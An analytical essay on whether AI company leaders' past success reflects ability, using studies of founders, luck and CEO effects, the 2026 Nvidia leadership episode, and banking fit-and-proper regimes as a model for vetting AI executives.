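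Past success could predict future success because able founders stay able, or because people give past winners more help. To tell these apart, Gompers and colleagues split each earlier result into timing and management. Timing can matter a great deal, since 52% of the computer companies founded in 1983 went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. The researchers measured timing by how well other founders did in the same industry and year, and attributed the rest to management. By this measure, a founder who failed with a computer company from 1983 had good timing but managed badly, while one who succeeded with a company from 1985 had the opposite record.

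Founders' timing and management at their first company predicted success at the next about equally well. Founders with better timing than three-quarters of the others had a 30.5% chance of succeeding the next time, against 23.7% for those with better timing than only a quarter. For management, the figures were 30.5% and 23.4%.

The researchers argued that timing is a skill, because founders who had picked a good industry and year tended to do so again. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because the pattern was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for both industry and year, and they traced it mainly to the internet and biotechnology. About three in five repeat founders stayed in the same industry, so some may just have worked in a field that boomed twice.

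Founders with good timing also went on to outperform others in the same industry and year, although good managers did not become better at timing. Gompers and colleagues concluded that past success itself partly causes later success. Engineers, suppliers and customers prefer to work with founders who have succeeded before, and their support makes the next company stronger. An investor may not care whether a founder succeeds through ability or reputation, but a board that wants good decisions should, because a reputation doesn't help anyone judge whether a model is safe to release. An earlier draft, *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, put more weight on skill and reported that venture capitalists earned higher returns when they backed previously successful founders.

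The experience of the venture capital firm hardly mattered when a founder had already succeeded:

| Founders' record | Chance of success with more experienced investors | With less experienced investors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one earlier success | 32.2% | 31.6% |
| Earlier failure only | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| First company | 20.9% | 14.3% |

Anyone can look up whether a founder's last company went public, so experienced investors have no advantage in identifying founders with that record. They may be better at choosing unproven founders or at helping them, but the figures don't show which.

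In the researchers' simplest comparison, investors did not reliably pay more for companies whose founders had succeeded before, so they got better odds at little or no extra cost. Repeat founders' new companies were valued at about $12 million on average in the first round of funding, in year-2000 dollars. AI investors have paid far more for a reputation, as they did at Safe Superintelligence, and whether a 30% chance of success is a good bet depends on the price.

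### Why the biggest winners may not be the ablest

About a quarter of the companies in that sample succeeded. Some leaders of AI companies have had much rarer successes, and among successes that rare, the link between results and ability can weaken or even reverse.

In an invented example of 1,000 founders, 900 are steady, and 1% of them, or 9, win very big. The other 100 are gamblers who are slightly less able and stake everything on long shots, and 10% of them, or 10, win very big. Gamblers are a tenth of the founders but 53% of the biggest winners (10 of 19). The biggest winners are therefore less able on average than the many steady founders who did moderately well. An investor who looks only at the winners sees bold people who were right and misses the 90 gamblers whose bets failed.

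*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) traces this reasoning to a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March. In that model, as the number of competitors grows, winning depends less on a competitor's usual performance and more on how widely their results vary.

The same effect can occur without gambling when one success makes the next more likely. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) presents a model in which people differ only a little in ability but a lot in how strongly one result affects the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a skilled player has an 80% chance of winning each round, regardless of earlier results. A streaky player has a 50% chance in the first round, then 95% after every win and 5% after every loss. The skilled player will win 50 rounds in a row about once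 in 70,000 attempts, and the streaky player about once in 25. Nearly everyone with a perfect score will therefore be a streaky player of average ability. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, describes a similar simulation in which five million players played 50 rounds, and those just below the top were often more skilled than those at the top.

Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern in pop music, based on 8,297 acts in the main American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best expected position for their next single, probably because their more modest hits had depended less on a lucky burst of word of mouth. Chart position is a rough measure of talent, and companies differ from songs, so the result supports the logic better than it supports any particular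 cut-off for founders.

This doesn't conflict with the study of repeat founders, because a past success can be a better sign than a past failure even if a huge success is no better a sign than an ordinary one.

AI companies have strong feedback of the kind Denrell and Liu describe. A laboratory with a successful model attracts users, money, chips and researchers, which help it build the next one, so its leader's results partly reflect an early lead. Success in separate fields is harder to explain as one lucky streak, so Elon Musk's results at both Tesla and SpaceX are better evidence of ability than two successes in one industry would be. However, fame from each company helped him raise money for others.

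A correct prediction can also be misleading evidence of good judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that someone who foresees an extreme event, such as a big hit, may be a poor forecaster. People who often make extreme predictions will sometimes get one right, and others remember that one. Amodei's early belief that language models would keep improving as they got much larger was an extreme prediction too, though he and his colleagues had measurements to support it, unlike a lucky guesser. Even so, his full list of forecasts, including the wrong ones, would be a fairer test than his best one.

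Repeated selection makes the remaining candidates more alike. According to Liu and Tsay, March found in the 1970s that the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents looked almost random. Everyone who survived several rounds of promotion was good, so they differed little, and circumstances mostly decided how their careers went from there. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, describes a model in which the survivors' average skill rises and then falls as selection continues. If the few people who could credibly run a frontier AI company are all very able, a board has less reason to believe that only one of them can do the job.

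### How much depends on the chief executive

Researchers have tried to measure how much the choice of chief executive matters by estimating the CEO effect, the share of differences in company performance statistically attributed to who holds the job. In *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (1972), Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor studied 167 large American companies over 20 years. They attributed 14.5% of the differences in profit margins to changes of leader, and larger shares to the industry and to the company itself.

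Markus Fitza argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014) that figures of this size are hard to tell apart from chance. Most chief executives serve for only a few years, so their good and bad luck doesn't average out, and the usual method credits the leftover luck to the person. Some simple arithmetic shows how large the error can be. If a company's profits vary purely at random over N years under k chief executives, the method will on average attribute this share of the variation to them:

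(k − 1) / (N − 1)

With four chief executives in 20 years, that is 3/19, or about 16%, even though none of the four made any difference.

Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (2017). They used a multilevel model, which estimates how much chief executives' average results would differ through luck alone and counts only the differences beyond that. They still found a substantial effect. Fitza answered in the same journal that most of this effect was due to chance.

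Better statistics can remove the effect of luck that changes from year to year, but not of luck that lasts. If demand for AI stays high for as long as one person is in charge, it raises every year's results, and either method may credit that person for the increase. Researchers also need to compare several chief executives from the same company, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI have each had only one.

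Boards usually replace a chief executive because something has changed at the company, so results before and after a replacement are hard to compare. *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, avoids this problem by using Danish records to study companies while their chief executives were in hospital. An illness takes the leader away at a time nobody chose, and the same person then returns to the same company.

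Profitability and investment fell at Danish companies when their chief executives were in hospital. The effect was larger at growing companies, at family-controlled ones and in industries that depend on skilled staff, descriptions that seem to fit a young AI laboratory. Hospital stays by other senior managers had no similar effect. This is good evidence that chief executives matter, but it shows the effect of suddenly losing one for a while, not how a permanent successor would have done. Most Danish companies are also small, and a large one has more people who can fill in.

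A leader who is right for the job at one time may not be right for it later. *Superstar CEOs* (2009), by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, studied chief executives who won prizes from American business magazines and other bodies between 1975 and 2002. Winners tend to have just had unusually good years, so their results would probably decline even without a prize. The paper therefore compared each winner with chief executives whose companies had looked just as likely to produce a winner.

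The winners' companies did worse afterwards than they had before, and worse than the comparison group. The winners also got higher pay, sat on more outside boards and wrote more books, and their companies were more likely to manipulate reported earnings. These effects were strongest at companies where shareholders had little power over managers. The comparison is reliable only if the researchers matched everything that affects both prizes and later results, which is hard to guarantee. Still, fame seems to have done the most damage where leaders were hard to restrain, which is worrying for AI companies whose celebrated founders hold most of the votes.

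### Nvidia with and without Jensen Huang

Share prices give a faster estimate of a leader's value, because investors react within minutes of a departure. A recent case is Nvidia, which sells most of the AI industry its chips. Jensen Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and ran it until November 2026, when he resigned during a board investigation. Nvidia announced his departure on 12 November, but neither its regulatory filing nor its press release gave a reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). The board had not publicly named a successor, so it made the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and started looking for one.

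Reports of that day's fall in the share price differ because journalists wrote them at different hours. The shares had closed at $173.73 the day before. Mint's *Nvidia stock plunges 14% to over one-year low as Jensen Huang quits* reports a fall of 14.3%, to $148.80. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* reports a fall of about 8% in the morning, and *Investors worry the AI trade might lose Nvidia's largesse after Huang* (2026) reports one of nearly 5% at 16:00 GMT. So investors' estimate of the loss shrank by almost two-thirds within hours. The shares had already fallen by as much as 8% on 9 November, when his departure was only a possibility, according to International Business Times UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns*.

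The board refused Huang's offer to come back, but reinstated him on 23 November. Associated Press' *Trump says ‘I believe my intervention was very important’* reports that the shares opened 33% higher at $165.57, which implies a price of about $124 the previous Friday. On that day's figures, his return added roughly $1 trillion to the company's value.

The true effect of Huang's return must be smaller than the rise in Nvidia's share price, because part of that rise came from a recovery across the market. Onmanorama's *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia chief executive, igniting tech surge* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq rose almost 6% and the S&P 500 4% in early trading after plunging on the Friday, though Nvidia's own troubles had helped cause the plunge. Nvidia's opening price was also still about 5% below its price on the eve of Huang's resignation, even though he had his job back. Other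 bad news had arrived in the meantime, including investigations into whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China.

Investors were also pricing more than Huang's skill as a manager. One analyst expected no sudden drop in revenue but worried about replacing Huang's vision. Others feared that a new leader would stop lending to and investing in Nvidia's customers. Nvidia had listed $164.5 billion of financial commitments, and lenders to data centres relied on its backing. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and AMI Labs have all taken Nvidia's money, so a change in its strategy could have hurt them whatever their own leaders did.

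Huang owned about 3.5% of Nvidia and had no supervoting shares, so on paper he was easy to remove. But *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board reversed its decision apparently at the behest of President Trump, who said it had decided "to do what we wanted them to do". The Trump administration had assured the directors that it had no national-security concerns about Huang's return. The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* reports that a petition for his reinstatement had also drawn more than 180,000 signatures, and quotes a market strategist calling him "too big to be fired".

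OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because their staff were about to leave. Nvidia's directors faced a falling share price and a president who wanted the old chief executive back. In both cases the company's dependence on one person protected the leader as well as supervoting shares might have done. If a board doesn't prepare a successor, the share price will fall when it dismisses even a chief executive who ought to go. With a well-prepared successor, Nvidia's shareholders might have lost much less, which would also have made it easier for the board to stand by the dismissal.

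### Leaders who know the work

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership at Bayes Business School, has argued that organisations do better under leaders who were good at the work the organisation does. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), she followed 55 British universities and measured each head's standing as a scholar by how often their work had been cited. Universities that appointed heads with more citations later improved more in national research assessments.

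Amanda Goodall's *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011) looked at the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialities: cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease. Hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher than those run by professional managers. *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (2011), which she wrote with Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, studied American professional basketball. Teams won more games under coaches who had been outstanding players, and the gain appeared within a new coach's first year.

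These results could also arise because good institutions attract experts. A famous hospital can hire a famous doctor to run it, but it would have scored well under anyone. The hospital study is the most open to this objection, because Goodall compared hospitals at one moment and the rankings relied partly on doctors' opinions of one another's hospitals. The university study partly answers it, since the scholars arrived before the improvement. But an ambitious university might appoint an eminent scholar as part of a larger plan that also includes more money and new professors. The basketball evidence answers the objection best, because clubs change coaches often while the rest of the club stays much the same. Still, the coaches were not assigned at random, and a great former player may choose a team that is about to improve.

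Goodall's explanation is that experts understand how the work gets done, set standards that staff respect, and are better at recognising talent. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017), by Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Oswald, supports part of this. In surveys of about 35,000 employees in Britain and the United States, people whose boss could do their job, or had worked up through the company, were much more satisfied. Their satisfaction also rose when they stayed in the same job and their boss became more competent. Satisfied staff are less likely to leave, which helps laboratories whose researchers get constant offers from competitors.

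This fits Yann LeCun's complaint about Alexandr Wang's lack of research experience. But Meta's models improved under Wang, Google's fell behind while a Nobel laureate headed its laboratory, and OpenAI became the best-known company in the field under a chief executive with no technical achievement. These cases are too few to overturn the research. They may mean that a leader can make up for a lack of expertise by giving strong scientists real authority, as Altman did in OpenAI's early years with Ilya Sutskever and Amodei, but only while those scientists stay.

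It is also unclear which expertise an AI company needs in its leader. A basketball coach's job is much closer to a player's than a chief executive's is to a researcher's. Running an AI laboratory involves raising billions, negotiating with governments and protecting models from thieves, and a person can design excellent models without knowing much about any of these. Technical achievement probably helps most with decisions that depend on understanding the models, such as how seriously to take a warning from the safety team, but Goodall's studies don't cover decisions of that kind.

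### Founders who keep control

At ordinary start-ups, investors often treat founders as temporary. In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Noam Wasserman studied 202 internet companies and found that founders were more likely to lose the chief executive's job after finishing the first product or raising a new round of money. These achievements change the job, because a company with a product needs someone who can sell it, and new investors gain the votes to insist on that.

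Wasserman's later study, *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), examined 6,130 American start-ups. Those whose founders still held the chief executive's post had valuations 17% to 22% lower, as did those whose founders still controlled the board. He concluded that many founders must choose between being rich and being in charge.

The lower valuations don't prove that founders manage worse. Investors may pay less for a company they can't control, even if it does well. Founders may also keep control of mediocre companies because no investor wants those companies enough to demand a say. In AI, by contrast, investors recently paid a high price for Thinking Machines despite Mira Murati's reported control of its board.

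Other research favours founders. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach calculated in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009) that shares in large American companies still run by their founders beat comparable shares by 8.3% a year between 1993 and 2002. However, these founders were still in charge because their boards had never found enough reason to dismiss them, and the less successful founders had already gone.

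In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), Michael Ewens and Matt Marx tried to measure how replacing a founder affects a start-up's performance. Start-ups did worse after replacing a founder in a simple comparison, but investors mostly replace founders when a company is already in trouble, so the comparison would look bad even if the new managers helped. Ewens and Marx therefore used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. Investors can find a replacement more easily where the law makes it easier for experienced executives to move, and the timing of a new state law does not depend on whether a particular founder is struggling.

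The result reversed when the analysis included only replacements that the legal changes had made more or less likely. In those cases, replacing founders improved performance. The method assumes that the laws affected start-ups only through the replacement of founders. If the laws also made it easier to hire engineers, for example, the new managers would look better than they were. Still, this is the strongest evidence that the power to remove a founder is valuable when used, and not only as a threat.

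It applies less well to AI laboratories, where few people could replace Murati or Sutskever and their staff might follow them out. But the founders of Meta and SpaceX have arranged things so that outsiders cannot replace them even when the company is old and large and good candidates are plentiful. The founders in Fahlenbrach's sample could have been dismissed, so their performance is poor evidence for a rule that nobody else may ever dismiss a founder.

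### Safety and harm to outsiders

None of these researchers measured how well leaders handle risks to people outside the company. They counted share sales, profits, valuations, citations and games won. The hospital scores come closest, because they partly reflect whether patients survive, but patients are customers who chose the hospital, and an AI model might harm people who aren't its customers. The finding that companies with prize-winning chief executives manipulated their earnings more often is relevant to honesty, but only towards investors.

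A good financial record can even hide a dangerous leader. In the invented example of the gamblers, a failed bet costs the founder and the investors their money. If some bets could also harm the public, the winners would still include many people who had taken that risk, and their records would show only that they had won.

Direct evidence about safety is also scarce, because serious accidents are rare. A leader whose decisions carried a 1% risk of disaster each year would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A leader with a tenth of that risk would have a 99% chance. Directors could hardly tell the two apart from results alone, so they would have to look at how each leader made decisions, including what warnings the leader received, whether the leader passed them on to the board, and what the leader gave up to act on them.

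## How banks vet executives, and what AI rules ask of company leaders

Before a bank can rely on its choice of chief executive, banking supervisors examine how that person makes decisions. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) does this for the largest banks in what it calls a fit-and-proper assessment. Nobody does a similar check on the heads of AI companies.

### The European Central Bank's test

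The ECB directly supervises a little over a hundred large banks, and national authorities supervise the rest. The ECB's test covers everyone on a bank's management body, meaning the chief executive, the other top executives and the outside directors who oversee them. According to the ECB's annual supervision report, there were 1,672 assessments in 2025. About a quarter were of executives and two-thirds were of outside directors.

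A new appointment is the usual trigger. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates guide to management* also lists a change of role, a renewal, a resignation, new facts about the person, and a bank's application for a licence. The assessment then has four steps:

1. The bank picks a candidate and makes its own checks. The ECB gives banks the primary responsibility for this and calls itself a "gatekeeper", according to JD Supra's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments*.
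2. The bank sends the candidate's file to the national supervisor, which the ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2017) calls the entry point.
3. National and ECB staff study the file, ask for whatever is missing and may interview the candidate. They must interview a new chief executive or chair of a stand-alone bank, or of the top bank in a group.
4. The ECB decides. European guidelines allow four months, and in 2025 it took 113 days on average.

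The ECB judges each candidate on five criteria:

- **Experience.** The ECB presumes that a chief executive has enough after ten recent years in banking or finance, much of it in senior management. Someone with less can still pass after a closer look.
- **Reputation.** Supervisors look at convictions, penalties, lawsuits and open investigations. ESMA and EBA's *Joint ESMA EBA guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2026), a draft from two other European regulators, groups reputation with honesty and integrity.
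- **Conflicts of interest and independence of mind.** A candidate's investments, relatives or other jobs might influence their decisions. Independence of mind means being willing to question colleagues and resist pressure to agree.
- **Time commitment.** At a large bank, EU law normally lets an executive hold no more than two outside directorships.
- **Collective suitability.** The board as a whole must know enough to run the bank and to challenge its managers.

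The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) added a section on individual accountability. If supervisors found serious failings at a bank where the candidate was a director, the ECB considers the candidate's part in them.

The ECB can approve a candidate, refuse, or approve with recommendations, obligations or conditions. A recommendation isn't binding. An obligation is binding, but the approval stands even if the bank neglects it. A condition, such as giving up another post by a certain date, must be met or the approval lapses.

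In 2025 the ECB had concerns about at least one criterion in 40.85% of its assessments, most often time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. It imposed 27 conditions and 122 obligations and made four recommendations. Banks tend to withdraw an application when the ECB signals that it may refuse, and they did so 30 times that year, in about 1.8% of cases, so formal refusals alone understate how strict the test is. Even so, most of the candidates about whom the ECB had concerns were approved without a condition, obligation or recommendation.

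The ECB can also reassess people who already hold a post, and remove them. Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers* reports that the ECB reassessed 17 managers in 2021. It removed none of them, but eight resigned before it finished. The bank itself had reported the new facts in only five of the 17 cases, so a test that relied on companies to report on their own leaders would have missed the other 12. The ECB also runs a website where anyone can report wrongdoing in confidence, and in 2025 it received 416 reports.

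### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

The ECB's test is mainly about whether a person should hold a post, while Britain also has rules about what that person is responsible for once in it. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on the banking crisis concluded that senior bankers had largely escaped responsibility, partly because nobody could show which of them had been in charge of what. Britain responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016.

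Regulators must approve each senior manager. The bank gives regulators a written statement of the manager's responsibilities and keeps a map of how all its senior managers' responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that part of the business, provided they can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. When hiring a senior manager, a bank must also get references from the person's employers over the previous six years, and those references must mention proven misconduct.

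The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators that run the regime, reviewed it in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving how individuals behaved. This is weak evidence, because the firms were describing their own conduct to their supervisor and the review had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's cost to firms while keeping its main principle.

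Regulators have punished few senior managers, but in 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 because he had not made sure that a supplier was ready before TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which then failed. An executive who approved the release of an AI model relying only on a supplier's or colleague's assurances could be in a similar position.

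The other case concerned honesty. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid a £642,430 fine in 2018 after trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and kept his job. He left in 2021, and two years later the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior posts for approving a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley denied misleading anyone, but in 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the accompanying fine. The evidence included emails from his years at a previous employer, which Barclays' shareholders could not have obtained, but regulators caught him only years after approving him.

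### The five criteria applied to an AI chief executive

Suppose a fictional founder of an American AI company had to pass the ECB's test. The founder has run the company for seven years, previously sold one small start-up, owns shares in an energy firm that supplies the company's data centres, and chairs another business. Two former colleagues accuse the founder of misleading them.

| Criterion | What public records could answer | What they could not |
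|---|---|---|
| Experience | Jobs held, papers published, what the start-up sold for | How the founder handled past warnings about safety |
| Reputation | Convictions, penalties, lawsuits, any sworn testimony | Whether the two colleagues are right; complaints made privately to the board |
| Conflicts and independence | Investments named in a prospectus or court filing; relatives in the company | Private investments; whether the founder stays out of decisions that affect them |
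| Time commitment | Other posts the founder holds | Hours actually worked |
| Collective suitability | Directors' names and careers; voting rules, if the company is listed | Whether directors hear bad news and ever act on it |

The experience criterion would be the hardest to adapt to AI companies. Ten years in banking is meaningful experience because banks have done roughly the same work for a long time, whereas ChatGPT appeared only in 2022. A supervisor could count the years a candidate spent running research teams, but would have little evidence that those years predict sound decisions about a dangerous model.

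The accusations would not be enough to fail the founder, because neither has led to a finding. But a supervisor could question both colleagues in confidence and demand documents the public never sees, such as the full report WilmerHale wrote for OpenAI's board. It could also make the founder sell the energy shares and give up the other chairmanship. The supervisor would most likely approve the founder with conditions.

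The test would also have to cover ownership. The ECB vets anyone who wants to buy 10% or more of a bank, because an unsuitable owner could do as much harm as an unsuitable manager. An AI founder with most of the votes would therefore be assessed twice, as chief executive and as shareholder. Since founders appoint themselves, a supervisor would have to decide when to do the first assessment. One possible trigger is the amount of computing power used in training, which some AI laws already use.

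### What the AI rules require

The European Union comes closest to the British approach. Its AI Act makes the developers of the most capable models assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for these risks:

- The board, or a committee of it, oversees how the company manages them.
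- Executives own the risks that arise from their part of the business.
- Someone such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors those executives.
- Internal or external auditors check that the system works.

Signatories also promise to give these people enough resources and to encourage a healthy attitude to risk, for example by letting staff raise concerns without punishment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Each company chooses who holds each responsibility, no authority approves its choices, and any fine falls on the company.

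California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance and report serious incidents to the state, and they may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Officers and directors must receive these reports at least quarterly, except for any whom a report accuses. The channel covers only safety, so it would have been little use for most of Murati's complaints about Altman, which concerned management and candour.

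New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks and incident reports. The office that enforces it is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. In 2024 the department issued guidance on how banks should check the character and fitness of their directors and senior officers. The RAISE Act has no equivalent for AI companies.

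The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make this approach federal law and add a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. It would also place outside evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is legally the weakest of these measures because nobody can enforce it in court. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia promised to "self-police", as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* puts it. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Company leaders signed it themselves, but it doesn't say what would make any of them unfit to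 lead.

The EU code, the two state laws and the accord regulate what the company does, but none assesses the person in charge. The industry's own plans have the same gap. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body to test models before release. FINRA also makes individual brokers pass exams, publishes their disciplinary records and can bar them from the industry, but the reported discussions concerned only models.

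### Vetting the person or limiting the office

The first argument for vetting is that everyone else is badly placed to judge an AI chief executive. Investors often respond to a founder's manner, and directors depend on the chief executive for information. A supervisor would own no shares and could compel answers. Executives might also treat their colleagues more honestly if they expected a supervisor to call those colleagues one day.

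Helen Toner voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and she said on The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 that she would of course do so again. But she did not conclude that OpenAI simply needs a more trustworthy boss. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said we are in a rather bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She argued for different structures and for involving more people with a wider range of views.

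An earlier interview shows why she might distrust a solution based on character. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she said that the leading companies were locked in a race. All of them would say they wanted to develop AI the right way, but she asked whether the public could trust them to do it with a competitor close behind. She also said they were improvising because there was no settled science of safe development. An honest successor to any of today's chief executives would face the same competitors and the same gaps in knowledge.

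Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to Altman's statement that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", because nobody elected him to make that choice. A fit-and-proper test can't settle who has the right to make it, since someone could pass all five criteria and still accept more risk on the public's behalf than the public wants.

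The problem with Toner's position is that structures depend on the people who run them. OpenAI's board had full legal power in 2023 but lost the fight over firing Sam Altman. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders, but no authority vets its trustees, who choose their own successors. Most of the rules above also depend on executives reporting incidents truthfully.

Supervisors vet the people who run banks, and the rules also limit what those people can do. EU law normally forbids one person to be both chair and chief executive of a bank, and capital rules limit the risks a bank can take whoever runs it. Toner makes a strong case against relying on vetting alone, but vetting would still help, especially against a leader who hides test results. Only a limit on the office would help if an honest leader releases a risky model because a rival is about to release one.

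Critics of vetting doubt that regulators know enough about AI. This is a serious problem when judging a candidate's experience or understanding of the risks. It matters much less for reputation, conflicts of interest and time for the job, which an official can check without knowing how a model works. Toner, whose research centre advises American lawmakers, accepted that Washington has a knowledge gap but said that congressional staff know more about AI than people think.

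Politics is a bigger danger, at least in the United States. An official who can declare a chief executive unfit can threaten one who criticises the government. Soon after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, apparently at President Trump's behest, Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* concluded that loyalty to the president is rewarded. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would lead enforcement. Mowshowitz warns that if that official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could, because the states would permanently lose their own powers. If such an official also had the power to vet executives, they could approve the president's friends without a real check.

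Banking regulators limit this danger with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, and candidates do use these safeguards. In 2024 an Irish tribunal found that the country's central bank had treated a candidate for fund directorships unfairly. After a review by Andrea Enria, the ECB's former head of supervision, the central bank set up a dedicated vetting unit and a committee under a deputy governor for important decisions, according to Arthur Cox's *Central Bank's gatekeeping expectations across firms and individuals*. An AI regulator would need the same independence from ministers, and creating such a regulator would be hard in the middle of a political fight over AI.

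The last objection is that banks with approved leaders have failed anyway. In 2010 British regulators accepted Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with very little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Banco Popular collapsed in 2017 under ECB supervision. These cases show that a test meant to screen out unsuitable people can't guarantee good ones, though nobody can know how many more banks would have failed without vetting.

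The ECB's figures suggest how little a test of the same strictness might change. If each of ten AI chief executives had the same 1.8% chance of a withdrawn application as a candidate at a bank, the chance that all ten would get through is

0.982^10 ≈ 0.83

or about five in six. The real chance would probably be lower, because former colleagues have made more serious allegations against some AI leaders than supervisors hear about a typical bank director.

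Britain's map of responsibilities avoids some of these objections because it doesn't require an official to judge anyone's character in advance. A law could make each AI company name the executive who decides whether to release a model, and penalise that person for ignoring a documented warning. Outside evaluators would then also have a named person to warn. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible-AI work at Meta, told The Deep View that such evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

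Personal liability can also discourage written records, since executives who fear a fine may prefer to hear bad news in conversation. Staff would then have to be willing to speak up, and some may fear for their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of that approach. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he hears mainly from people who have fallen out with their employers. David Robinson, who chose to resign after more than three years working on safety transparency at OpenAI, wrote in The Atlantic that the moment calls for a humility that "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence".
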